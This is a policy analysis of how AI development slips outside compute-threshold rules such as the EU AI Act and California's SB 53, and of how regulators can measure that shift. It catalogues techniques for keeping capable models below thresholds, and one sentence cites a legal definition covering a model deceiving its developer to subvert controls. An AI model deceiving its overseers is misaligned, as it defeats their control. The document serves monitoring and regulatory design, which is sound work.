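# Monitoring AI Activity That Moves Outside a Regulation's Scope

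## What a headline AI rule covers and how activity moves outside it

Governments that regulate advanced AI usually impose duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents, on only some developers and models. The rule often applies above a threshold of computing power used in training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, defends that choice on practical grounds, because a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, a regulator can verify it afterwards, and more computing power has generally meant a more capable model. Work outside the rule continues, and some of it can replace work that the rule covers. Public authorities and outside researchers have the job of finding out how much work has moved and why.

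California's law for the most powerful AI models sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than that to train, some of them far less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. The law therefore did not treat some of the most powerful models as frontier models.

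The California threshold is an example of a headline rule, the main and most visible requirement of a regulation. Substitute activity is AI development or use that replaces the regulated activity and falls outside the rule, whether or not anyone intended to avoid it. Anthropic does not appear to be avoiding the rule. It believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold ten times lower for large developers, which would probably cover more of its own models. But a state official who wants to know about capable models is in much the same position as if Anthropic were avoiding the rule, because the law no longer guarantees a report.

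### Compute, and the stages at which developers spend it

Compute here means the amount of computation used for a task, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* compares it to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed.

A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns general patterns from a very large body of text. Post-training is any training after that, including fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that the reinforcement-learning stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Inference is running a finished model, which happens every time it answers a user.

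IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives figures that show how much post-training can add. It compares pre-training loss, a measure of how badly the raw model predicts text (lower is better), with scores on a general index of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, yet the three scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. These figures don't measure how much compute the reinforcement learning took, but they show that a measure of pre-training alone can rank models in the wrong order. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also warned that limiting pre-training alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. His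 own company might make that shift.

The main laws count some of the compute used beyond the final pre-training run. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" in its compute count. The EU count is also cumulative and includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. Third-party estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, so a published estimate and the legal figure for the same model may measure different things.

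Neither count covers ordinary use after release. A single request takes far less compute than training, but across hundreds of millions of users the total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. The amount of compute used after release also affects what a model can do. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit on how much compute an AI agent could use on a test and found that its measured capability changed. Two users with different compute budgets can therefore get rather different capabilities from the same model, while the training figure stays fixed.

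### The rules and their triggers

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can also designate models |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A model above 10^26 operations; extra duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
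| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; yearly audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| US chip export controls | In force | The chip's performance, its destination and its user |
| Companies' own access limits | Voluntary, sometimes at a government's request | The company's view of the model's dangers and of the customer |

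California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's. The EU's threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criteria, or of expecting it to, and may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, whatever its compute, according to the law firm Steptoe. A company that modifies an existing model may itself count as a provider, and an indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute.

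California's SB 53 has a sharper boundary, which can separate models within one company as well as one company from another. The law places some duties on any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above its threshold, and more on those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', passed $500 million in the previous year. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but only those involving frontier models. A company that is a frontier developer because of one very large model therefore doesn't have to report incidents involving its smaller models, though the law encourages it to. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence, in which companies disclose information and public bodies check it. The law produces less of that evidence about models outside its definition.

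McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. The complaint is fair, but compute was perhaps not the only obstacle, because SB 53 also defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers certain events that cause death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), and a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company might meet none of these tests, however much compute was used to train the model.

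The legislature knowingly left some models and companies outside the law. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that, to meet opponents' concerns, the bill's sponsors had excluded models below the compute line and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The final text acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. In November 2026 the Governor of California published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations would also require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

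AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes how New York and Illinois have followed California with laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York revenue figure comes from *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a payments news site, and the date of the Illinois audits comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports with California's tiered deadlines. A report on the same incident could be due in New York well before it is due in California.

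Export controls restrict advanced chips, which affects who can train large models but doesn't limit the models themselves. But in June 2026 the US government reportedly applied an export control directive to models. Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers after an order to limit them to US nationals, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026). Anthropic had already chosen to offer Mythos only to a small group of trusted customers at first. Later in June, OpenAI told its staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer during a preview period, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026) reported. Customers who are refused one model may still get similar capability some other way.

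A fixed compute line covers more models over time as developers spend more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above the EU line by the end of 2028. Developers also get more capability from each FLOP, so more of the models below the line are worth worrying about. Lowering the line would bring more of those models into scope, but it would also further increase the number of models covered. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 that a cutoff at 10^25 could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His objection is strongest against a compute line used alone. Anthropic's own federal framework, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*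 (2026), would add a second condition of more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

### Evasion, avoidance, relocation and ordinary progress

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an authority expected ten new models above its threshold this year and counted six, while four surprisingly capable models turned up outside the rule. One of the four developers may have trained above the threshold and concealed it, another may have cut a training run short to stay below it, a third may have trained in a country with no such rule, and the fourth may have found a better algorithm. The authority's count doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

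Unlawful evasion means breaking a rule that applies, for instance by not declaring a covered training run or by sending controlled chips to a forbidden buyer. It may be rare for the largest training runs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from late 2024, argued that a company ready to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is very unlikely to lie to the government about it, given a good chance of getting caught. That seems right when a well-known company would have to hide a whole model. The argument is weaker when a company only has to understate a figure slightly, and weaker still for chips. Chip smuggling does happen, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions it in discussing how Chinese developers keep up.

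In lawful avoidance, someone changes their plans because of a rule, and the rule then no longer applies. For example, a developer might stop a training run just below the threshold to escape the duties. This breaks no law, and where legislators moved the threshold to spare certain companies, they may have wanted this result.

When an activity relocates, it stays much the same but is done by someone else or somewhere else. US controls on strong encryption in the 1990s are a well-known precedent. According to Solicitors Journal, they failed largely because good encryption software became freely available around the world, so the controls handicapped American companies without much benefit to security. Frontier AI differs because companies mostly sell access to models they run themselves, on hardware few others own, although openly available models are narrowing that difference. Activity that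 a rule suppresses in one country also does not automatically reappear in another. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese AI is six or seven months behind the US, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. If that is right, a US slowdown would also slow China to some extent, and relocation would replace only part of what the US gave up.

Ordinary technical progress, which would have happened without any rule, appears to be large. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that once needed 10^26 FLOP would need 10^25 after about 3.3 doublings, or roughly 30 months. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, which would shorten the interval. *Training Compute Thresholds*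 (2024) had already warned that such gains could weaken the link between a given compute threshold and a given level of risk.

To identify evasion, a monitor must determine whether the rule legally applied. To identify avoidance or relocation, it must determine whether the rule prompted the change, which requires a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. A developer may also have mixed motives, such as pursuing a more efficient method mainly to save money and partly because a smaller run means less paperwork, and no outside measurement will separate the two cleanly.

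This is why a monitor should measure all four before judging anyone's intent. The shares have to add up to the whole shift, so an authority that leaves out ordinary progress will attribute its share to avoidance or evasion, and may accuse a company of dodging a rule when it only got better at its work. Four days before Anthropic's disclosure, for example, Sacks had put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. Anyone who took that figure as normal for every leading developer would have found a frontier model below 10^26 suspicious. The right response also depends on the cause. Evasion calls for enforcement, but if progress has made a threshold outdated, the threshold needs to change. The danger from a capable model does not depend on why it escaped the rule, so a monitor can act on the size of the shift while the question of motive is still open.

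### Who watches

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the rules for general-purpose models. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of safety incidents, and New York and Illinois administer their own laws from January. The US Commerce Department runs the export controls on chips. The research group Epoch AI projects how many notable models will pass given levels of compute. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tests what models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on publicly available models.

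METR has also worked inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

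## Listing the likely substitutes before measuring anything

An authority can only count the kinds of activity it has thought to look for. Before collecting any figures, it should list the ways developers and users could do much the same thing outside the rule. The simplest method is to go through the rule term by term and ask what could replace the activity each term names, what trace the replacement would leave, and who holds the data.

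Single words can affect what the EU's compute threshold covers. The AI Act presumes systemic risk when the cumulative compute "used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The word "training" excludes compute used to run the model, and "its" leaves unclear whether to count compute used to train an older model from which the new one learned. The duties also apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, so a company that keeps a model for its own staff may have no duties. The table applies the same analysis to a chip export control and a restriction on access to a model.

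| Rule | Term in the rule | Possible substitute | Trace it leaves | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Training | More compute spent on each request to a smaller model | Higher cost and running time per task; test scores that rise with the budget | Developer, cloud companies, evaluators |
| Compute threshold | The model's own compute | Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another | A small model that scores close to a much larger one; large volumes of generated training text | Developers of both models |
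| Compute threshold | A new model | Further training or enlargement of an existing model | Weights or design in common with an earlier model | Developer, platforms that host models |
| Compute threshold | Release on the market | Use inside the developer's own company | Heavy computing with no matching release | Developer, cloud companies |
| Chip export control | The chip's performance | A larger number of weaker or locally made chips | Chip orders, new data centres, electricity demand | Chip makers, power companies |
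| Chip export control | The destination | Renting controlled chips in another country | Cloud contracts and payments | Cloud companies |
| Chip export control | The user | Purchase through an intermediary | Chips missing from the declared site | Chip makers, distributors, customs offices |
| Access restriction | The named model | A rival or openly available model of similar capability | Downloads; test scores close to the restricted model's | Hosting platforms, evaluators |
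| Access restriction | The approved customer | Use through somebody else's account | Accounts that share payment details or send similar requests | Developer, resellers |

Private companies hold most of the data in the last column, and some of them have no duties under the rule. Cloud companies are probably the most useful source on large training runs, because a few identifiable customers book long jobs. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that inference is harder to follow. Requests arrive in huge numbers, often from software, and inspecting them individually intrudes on users' privacy. A model running on a user's own computer leaves no cloud record. A substitute should stay on the list even if nobody can supply data on it, so that the authority can report what it cannot monitor.

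### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, drew up such a list for the EU AI Act. It covers "avoision", conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To be included, a behaviour had to comply with the letter of the Act, run against its purpose, and make economic sense for the firm. The economic motive is plausible, since they cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems. They sort the behaviours into three tiers, according to how far the law already applies to the firm.

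In the scope tier, a firm tries to stay outside the Act. The Act applies to foreign companies when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. A company might run its system abroad, give the result to an employee there, and send only the employee's decision to European customers. It could then argue that no AI output had reached the EU. The risk to customers might be much the same, because people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice. Similarly, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to get similar plants that didn't legally count as modified.

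Firms in the exemptions tier are covered by the law but claim relief that legislators meant for others. The Act lifts some duties from open-source models, and a company could call a model open while publishing it on restrictive terms. This entry has already changed, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude models from the exemption if their licences allow only research use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. The exemption never covered models with systemic risk. A monitor can check most of this by reading the licence.

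The categories tier covers firms that accept that the Act applies to them but aim for a lighter class within it. An AI system built for schools can count as high-risk, which brings heavier duties than those on a general-purpose model that schools happen to use. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses of this type to December 2027 but did not defer those on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Until then, a school product gains little from presenting itself as a general-purpose model. Because such incentives change with the Act's timetable, each entry on a monitor's list needs a date.

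Yew and colleagues had little direct evidence of firms doing any of this because the Act was so new, so they relied on precedents from other laws. They also warn that courts may reject some of the arguments. A monitor can borrow their tiers as places to search, but should drop their requirement that the behaviour run against the law's purpose. A developer that finds a way to train with less compute would not meet that requirement, but its models would still be missing from the authority's count.

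### Substitutes for training compute

Keeping a capable model under the compute threshold also belongs to the categories tier. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, January 2025) studies four techniques for doing this and proposes a counting rule for each. The paper was written with two thresholds in mind, the EU's 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 FLOP in a US executive order that the government has since revoked. Its rules are still a good starting point, though some of the numbers are out of date.

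**Fine-tuning.** Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training, and Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models when Pistillo and Villalobos made their proposal. No regulator could follow all of them, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model. They used the Chinchilla scaling law, in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute to the power −0.15. The error varied by about 1% from chance alone, so they required a fall of about 2% to count as a real improvement. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute. They rounded the extra 14.4% to 15% and proposed that fine-tuning should count once it passes that share of the original compute, whether in one run or in total over several.

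The calculation assumes that a FLOP spent on fine-tuning improves a model about as much as one spent on pre-training, and later evidence has undermined this. A 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on it through further training in reasoning. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so a 15% rule would not have covered it. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, but the same amount of further pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

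*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case from outside the big AI companies, in which Thomson Reuters improved Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The final training run cost under $450,000. The average score across their benchmarks, which lean towards legal work, rose from 73.0 to 78.5, against 79.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, but the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The whole effort cost about $40 million, mostly for research and infrastructure that the company can reuse, so a newcomer could not repeat it for the price of the last run. Even so, a monitor that lists only models trained from scratch would miss work like this. I would make counting automatic at 15%, and list reasoning training whatever its share.

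**Model reuse.** In distillation, a smaller student model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher. Kickstarting also uses trained models as teachers but lets the student surpass them, and reincarnation uses earlier agents to speed up reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that reuse can cut compute by a factor of up to about ten. They suggested regulating the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or dividing the threshold by ten for reused models, which would lower the EU's threshold for them to 10^24 FLOP.

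The tenfold saving is a rough figure. Their examples include a student trained with 50 times less compute than its teacher, but their chart shows the best distilled models matching ordinary ones with 60% less compute, or 2.5 times less. Training a student with far less compute than its teacher is easier than matching the teacher's performance. Epoch AI adds the case of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the compute. The saving therefore depends heavily on how much lost performance the regulator will overlook. Epoch AI also reports that distillation is becoming standard practice at leading developers, so finding it is not evidence of avoidance. When a developer distils a rival's model through fraudulent accounts, the rival holds the best evidence.

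**Model expansion.** A developer can add untrained parameters to a trained model and then train the larger model, which learns faster than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos found compute savings of 20 to 76% in the literature and proposed a threshold of 5 × 10^24 FLOP for expanded models in the EU, or 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest saving. The 76% comes from an image model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two small language models. These models are tiny by current standards, so the range is weak evidence of what a leading developer would save.

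**Inference.** A developer can also spend more compute each time the model answers, such as by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising inference compute two to three orders of magnitude (100 to 1,000 times) above the usual level can replace about two orders of magnitude of training compute. Gains usually level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where five or six orders of magnitude can replace three or four. Pistillo and Villalobos would count the training compute that inference replaces toward the training total, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run at 1,000 times the normal inference compute would count as a 10^26 FLOP model.

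They thought this might be rare because it makes every request more expensive. Since then, developers have trained models to think for longer, and the extra expense is now a normal part of the product. The exchange rate needs measuring again for these models, because the older estimates relied partly on sampling many answers from models without such training. Fine-tuning and inference are also no longer separate substitutes, since reasoning training makes the longer thinking useful.

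The four techniques do not include tools, although Pistillo and Villalobos suggested that others study the software around a model. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's models much better at programming by connecting them to other software. This takes no extra training compute, so no correction to a training compute count would capture the improvement.

### How the EU counts compute and modified models

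Under its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, this includes the compute used to generate samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. When a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, the compute behind those weights also counts, so the Commission would add up the compute from both stages of an expanded model.

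The Commission does not count the compute used to train a teacher model. A student model distilled from a teacher trained far above 10^25 FLOP could therefore have only its own training, plus the generation of private training data, counted against the threshold. The count also excludes reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, as well as evaluations and failed experiments. The Commission says this list may change.

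*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting more, including teacher models and abandoned branches of a project. It would exempt free open resources unless the same developer released them recently, for example within six months. It also proposes that developers file itemised reports. This may be the most valuable part for a monitor, because a shift from pre-training to distillation would show up in the items even if the total stayed below the threshold.

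The rules depend on who does the later training as well as how much there is. The European Commission treats everything the original provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model, whether before or after release, so the provider has to keep tracking total training compute as it grows. When another company modifies the model, the indicative test is one-third of the original training compute. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifications pass this test "only in exceptional circumstances". One-third is more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed, although their figure is for deciding what counts toward a model's total, not who carries the duties.

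If the company modifying a model does not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at one-third of 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 otherwise. Because these fallbacks are a hundred times apart, the same modification can fall below one and above the other. Thomson Reuters never used more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips at once, and the last run took three weeks. At roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, that is at most about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the fallbacks applied, the company would stay below the threshold for a systemic-risk original, 3.3 × 10^24, but would almost certainly exceed the one for an ordinary original, 3.3 × 10^22. A company that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk original takes on the systemic-risk duties, while for ordinary models the documentation covers only the modification.

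In September 2026 Ansari found that no existing threshold regime bases a duty on inference compute. The comparison covered the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory code, but not the US state laws. The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to keep assessing risks while the models are in use. But a model whose training compute is below the threshold stays outside the threshold rule, however much inference compute it uses.

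### One model counted three ways

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP for post-training, including 1 × 10^24 to build a reward model.

| What the count includes | Total | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Pre-training and all post-training | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, without the reward model | 1.0 × 10^25 | No, because the total has to exceed the line |

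An outside researcher who estimates only the pre-training run would put this model 40% below the threshold, even though its developer might have to notify the Commission. The developer's figure is also imprecise, since the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. With that margin, an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 could mean anything from 7.7 × 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^25.

If a different company did the post-training, it would have used 83% as much compute as the original developer, well over one-third, so it would become a provider. The compute used to train the original model counts towards its total, so the model could still cross 10^25. But if another company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to an open model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the addition is only 31% of the original, so on the indicative test the second company isn't a provider. If the original developer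 had done the same work, the presumption of systemic risk would apply. This can happen with any original model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so a monitor should keep open models between that figure and the threshold on its list and check for modified versions.

### An open category and a date for revision

A list of likely substitutes includes only what its writers thought of. The AI Act began with this problem. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its uses, such as screening job applicants, and did not fully anticipate models that could serve thousands of uses at once. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation that August. Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, more than two years later. Outsiders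 saw the gap early, which is a good reason to let them propose entries to the list.

The list therefore needs an open category for anything the authority notices but cannot attribute to a listed substitute, such as a model that matches the covered ones in tests on far less declared compute, or an unexplained drop in notifications. The European Commission's power to designate models regardless of their compute is similar, because the Commission doesn't have to know which technique the developer used. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, once a model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

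The list also needs a fixed date for revision. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines as soon as necessary, but has set no date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the compute threshold, which dates from 2023, and that it had not committed to doing so. Casper and colleagues recommend revising thresholds and counting standards every three or six months. A list of substitutes is much easier to change than a legal threshold, so a monitor could reasonably revise it every three months even while the law stays the same.

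## Setting a baseline and calculating how much activity moved

Once an authority has its list of substitutes, it can start counting, and most of the counts will rise because nearly everything in AI is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. An authority that assumed activity would double each year would find 25% more than it expected after one year and 56% more after two, even if no developer had responded to a rule.

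Without a baseline, a rise in unregulated activity therefore doesn't prove that the rule caused activity to move. The baseline is what would have happened without the rule. Nobody can observe that, so an authority has to estimate it from the data it has. There are four common ways to do this, and an authority with enough data should try more than one.

### Extending the trend from before the rule

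The simplest method is to fit a growth rate to several years of figures from before the rule and extend it. The estimated effect is the gap between the extended trend and the observed figure. An authority needs consistent figures, the date developers began to respond, and some reason to believe that the old growth would have continued without the rule.

Growth in AI often changes for reasons unrelated to regulation. Until 2025, each new GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much compute as earlier versions. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend, but OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5. A baseline that extended the trend would have shown a missing training run ten times the size of California's threshold.

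Chip supply and cost explain the drop well enough. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the processors used for AI) at the start of 2025, and that a run on that scale would have tied up about half of them for three months. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve performance. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's own figures that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5 being larger. An authority that attributed the growth of post-training in those years to a compute rule would probably have mistaken a technical change for avoidance.

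Pre-training then started improving again with GPT-5.3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites METR's estimate that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A trend fitted to the earlier period would have underestimated this improvement, and one fitted to 2025 alone could have underestimated it even more.

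### Comparing with a group outside the rule

Difference-in-differences uses a second group that faces the same market but not the rule. The authority measures how much each group changed and subtracts:

effect = change in the covered group − change in the uncovered group

Comparing the changes in the two groups removes the effect of anything that affects both equally, such as cheaper chips or an algorithm that everyone adopts. It works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Data from earlier years can show whether their trends used to be parallel, although that doesn't guarantee they would have stayed so.

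Two groups can grow "in parallel" by adding the same number of runs or by growing at the same rate, and the choice between these meanings matters a lot in a fast-growing field. Suppose covered developers' runs just below a threshold rise from 4 to 12 a year, while uncovered developers' runs of the same size rise from 2 to 5. If both groups would otherwise have added the same number of runs, the covered group has 8 − 3 = 5 extra runs. If both would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the covered group would have reached 4 × 2.5 = 10 runs anyway, which leaves 2 extra runs. Growth rates are usually the better choice for AI, but an authority should publish both results.

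It is also hard to find a comparison group that the rule doesn't affect. The EU's duties apply to models on the EU market wherever their developers are based, so they cover most of the leading companies. Chinese developers that don't sell in Europe face export controls on chips, which give them a separate reason to save compute. California's $500 million revenue test would in principle allow a comparison of companies just above and below it, but probably very few companies of that size train models above 10^26 FLOP.

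Relocation causes a further error because the method double-counts the movement that the authority wants to measure. If three runs move from covered developers to uncovered ones, the first group falls by three and the second rises by three, so the subtraction gives an effect of six. One remedy is to choose a comparison group that could not easily take on the displaced work, though such a group is less likely to have followed the same trend.

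### Counting cases bunched just below a threshold

Bunching analysis uses the sizes of training runs to set the baseline, so it doesn't need an earlier period or a second group. The authority sorts the runs by size and counts how many fall in each size band. Without a rule, the counts should change fairly smoothly from one band to the next. If some developers keep their runs below the threshold to avoid the duties, a pile appears just below it and a gap just above it. The authority fits a smooth curve to the counts in bands further from the threshold, extends it across the threshold, and measures the pile and the gap against the curve.

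Calculating how much activity moved from the bunching near a threshold requires many cases, accurate sizes and a limit on how far people move. The method in *Causal Inference under Threshold Manipulation* (2025) assumes that all the bunching lies within a set distance of the threshold. For a threshold of 50,000, for example, the distance was 10,000 either way, and a check confirmed that the estimated bunching was almost zero at 40,000 and 60,000.

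The same proportions around California's threshold would give a zone from 8 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If a developer trimmed a run to stay out of scope, the run would fall inside this zone. If the developer switched to distillation or reasoning training instead, the run might use only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the analysis would treat it as normal background. A bunching analysis can therefore detect trimming but will miss most of the substitutes on an authority's list.

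A cluster of training runs just under the threshold still needs careful interpretation. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay from April 2024, compares compute thresholds with the size thresholds in US banking law. Banks generally want to grow, so a bank that stays just under a size limit is acting against its usual interest. Developers, however, try to use less compute even without a rule because compute costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason. A general drift towards smaller runs is therefore weak evidence of avoidance, but a cluster just under 10^26 is stronger evidence because saving money gives a developer no particular reason to stop there. The authority can run the same test at a size with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10^25. If a similar cluster appears there, the method is detecting something other than the law's effect.

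No published study appears to have tested for bunching at either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The public data probably include too few models for such a test. An earlier count by Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, spread over a wide range of sizes. If a size band would normally contain two models a year, five or more would appear by chance in about 5% of years.

The sizes are also uncertain, since developers seldom publish them and outsiders have to estimate. With an error of 30% either way, a model whose true size is 9 × 10^24 could be placed on either side of the EU line. For models without reported details, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark performance. This is reasonable for a general survey but bad for a bunching test, because it overestimates compute for models that perform unusually well for their size. The models most likely to be substitutes would then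 appear above the threshold. Epoch AI also warns that smaller models are less likely to be documented or to count as notable, so public lists are less complete below the line, where an authority would look for bunching.

Anthropic disclosed that it trained some of its 2026 models with far less than 10^26 FLOP, which is weak evidence against bunching just below the threshold. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes post-training, so it is closer to California's count than most outside estimates are. But Anthropic has not given exact figures for each model, and according to a reply on the same page, its largest models may still have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

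### Comparing two records of the same flow

Sometimes two parties record the same transaction and only one of them has a reason to misreport it. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used such records to study smuggling and false declarations in trade between Hong Kong and China. Hong Kong recorded what it exported to China, and Chinese customs recorded what arrived from Hong Kong. Without evasion or errors, the two figures for each product should match.

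Fisman and Wei defined the evasion gap for each product as the logarithm of Hong Kong's reported exports minus the logarithm of China's reported imports. They tested whether the gap was larger for products that China taxed more heavily, counting both tariffs and value-added tax. They mainly used data from 1998, when China's tariff schedule stayed the same all year. They started with 5,113 product categories and removed those with missing trade figures or inconsistent tax rates, and those in which direct exports made up less than 1% of what Hong Kong sent to China, which left 1,663. The estimated slope was 2.93, meaning that one extra percentage point of tax was associated with a gap about 3% larger.

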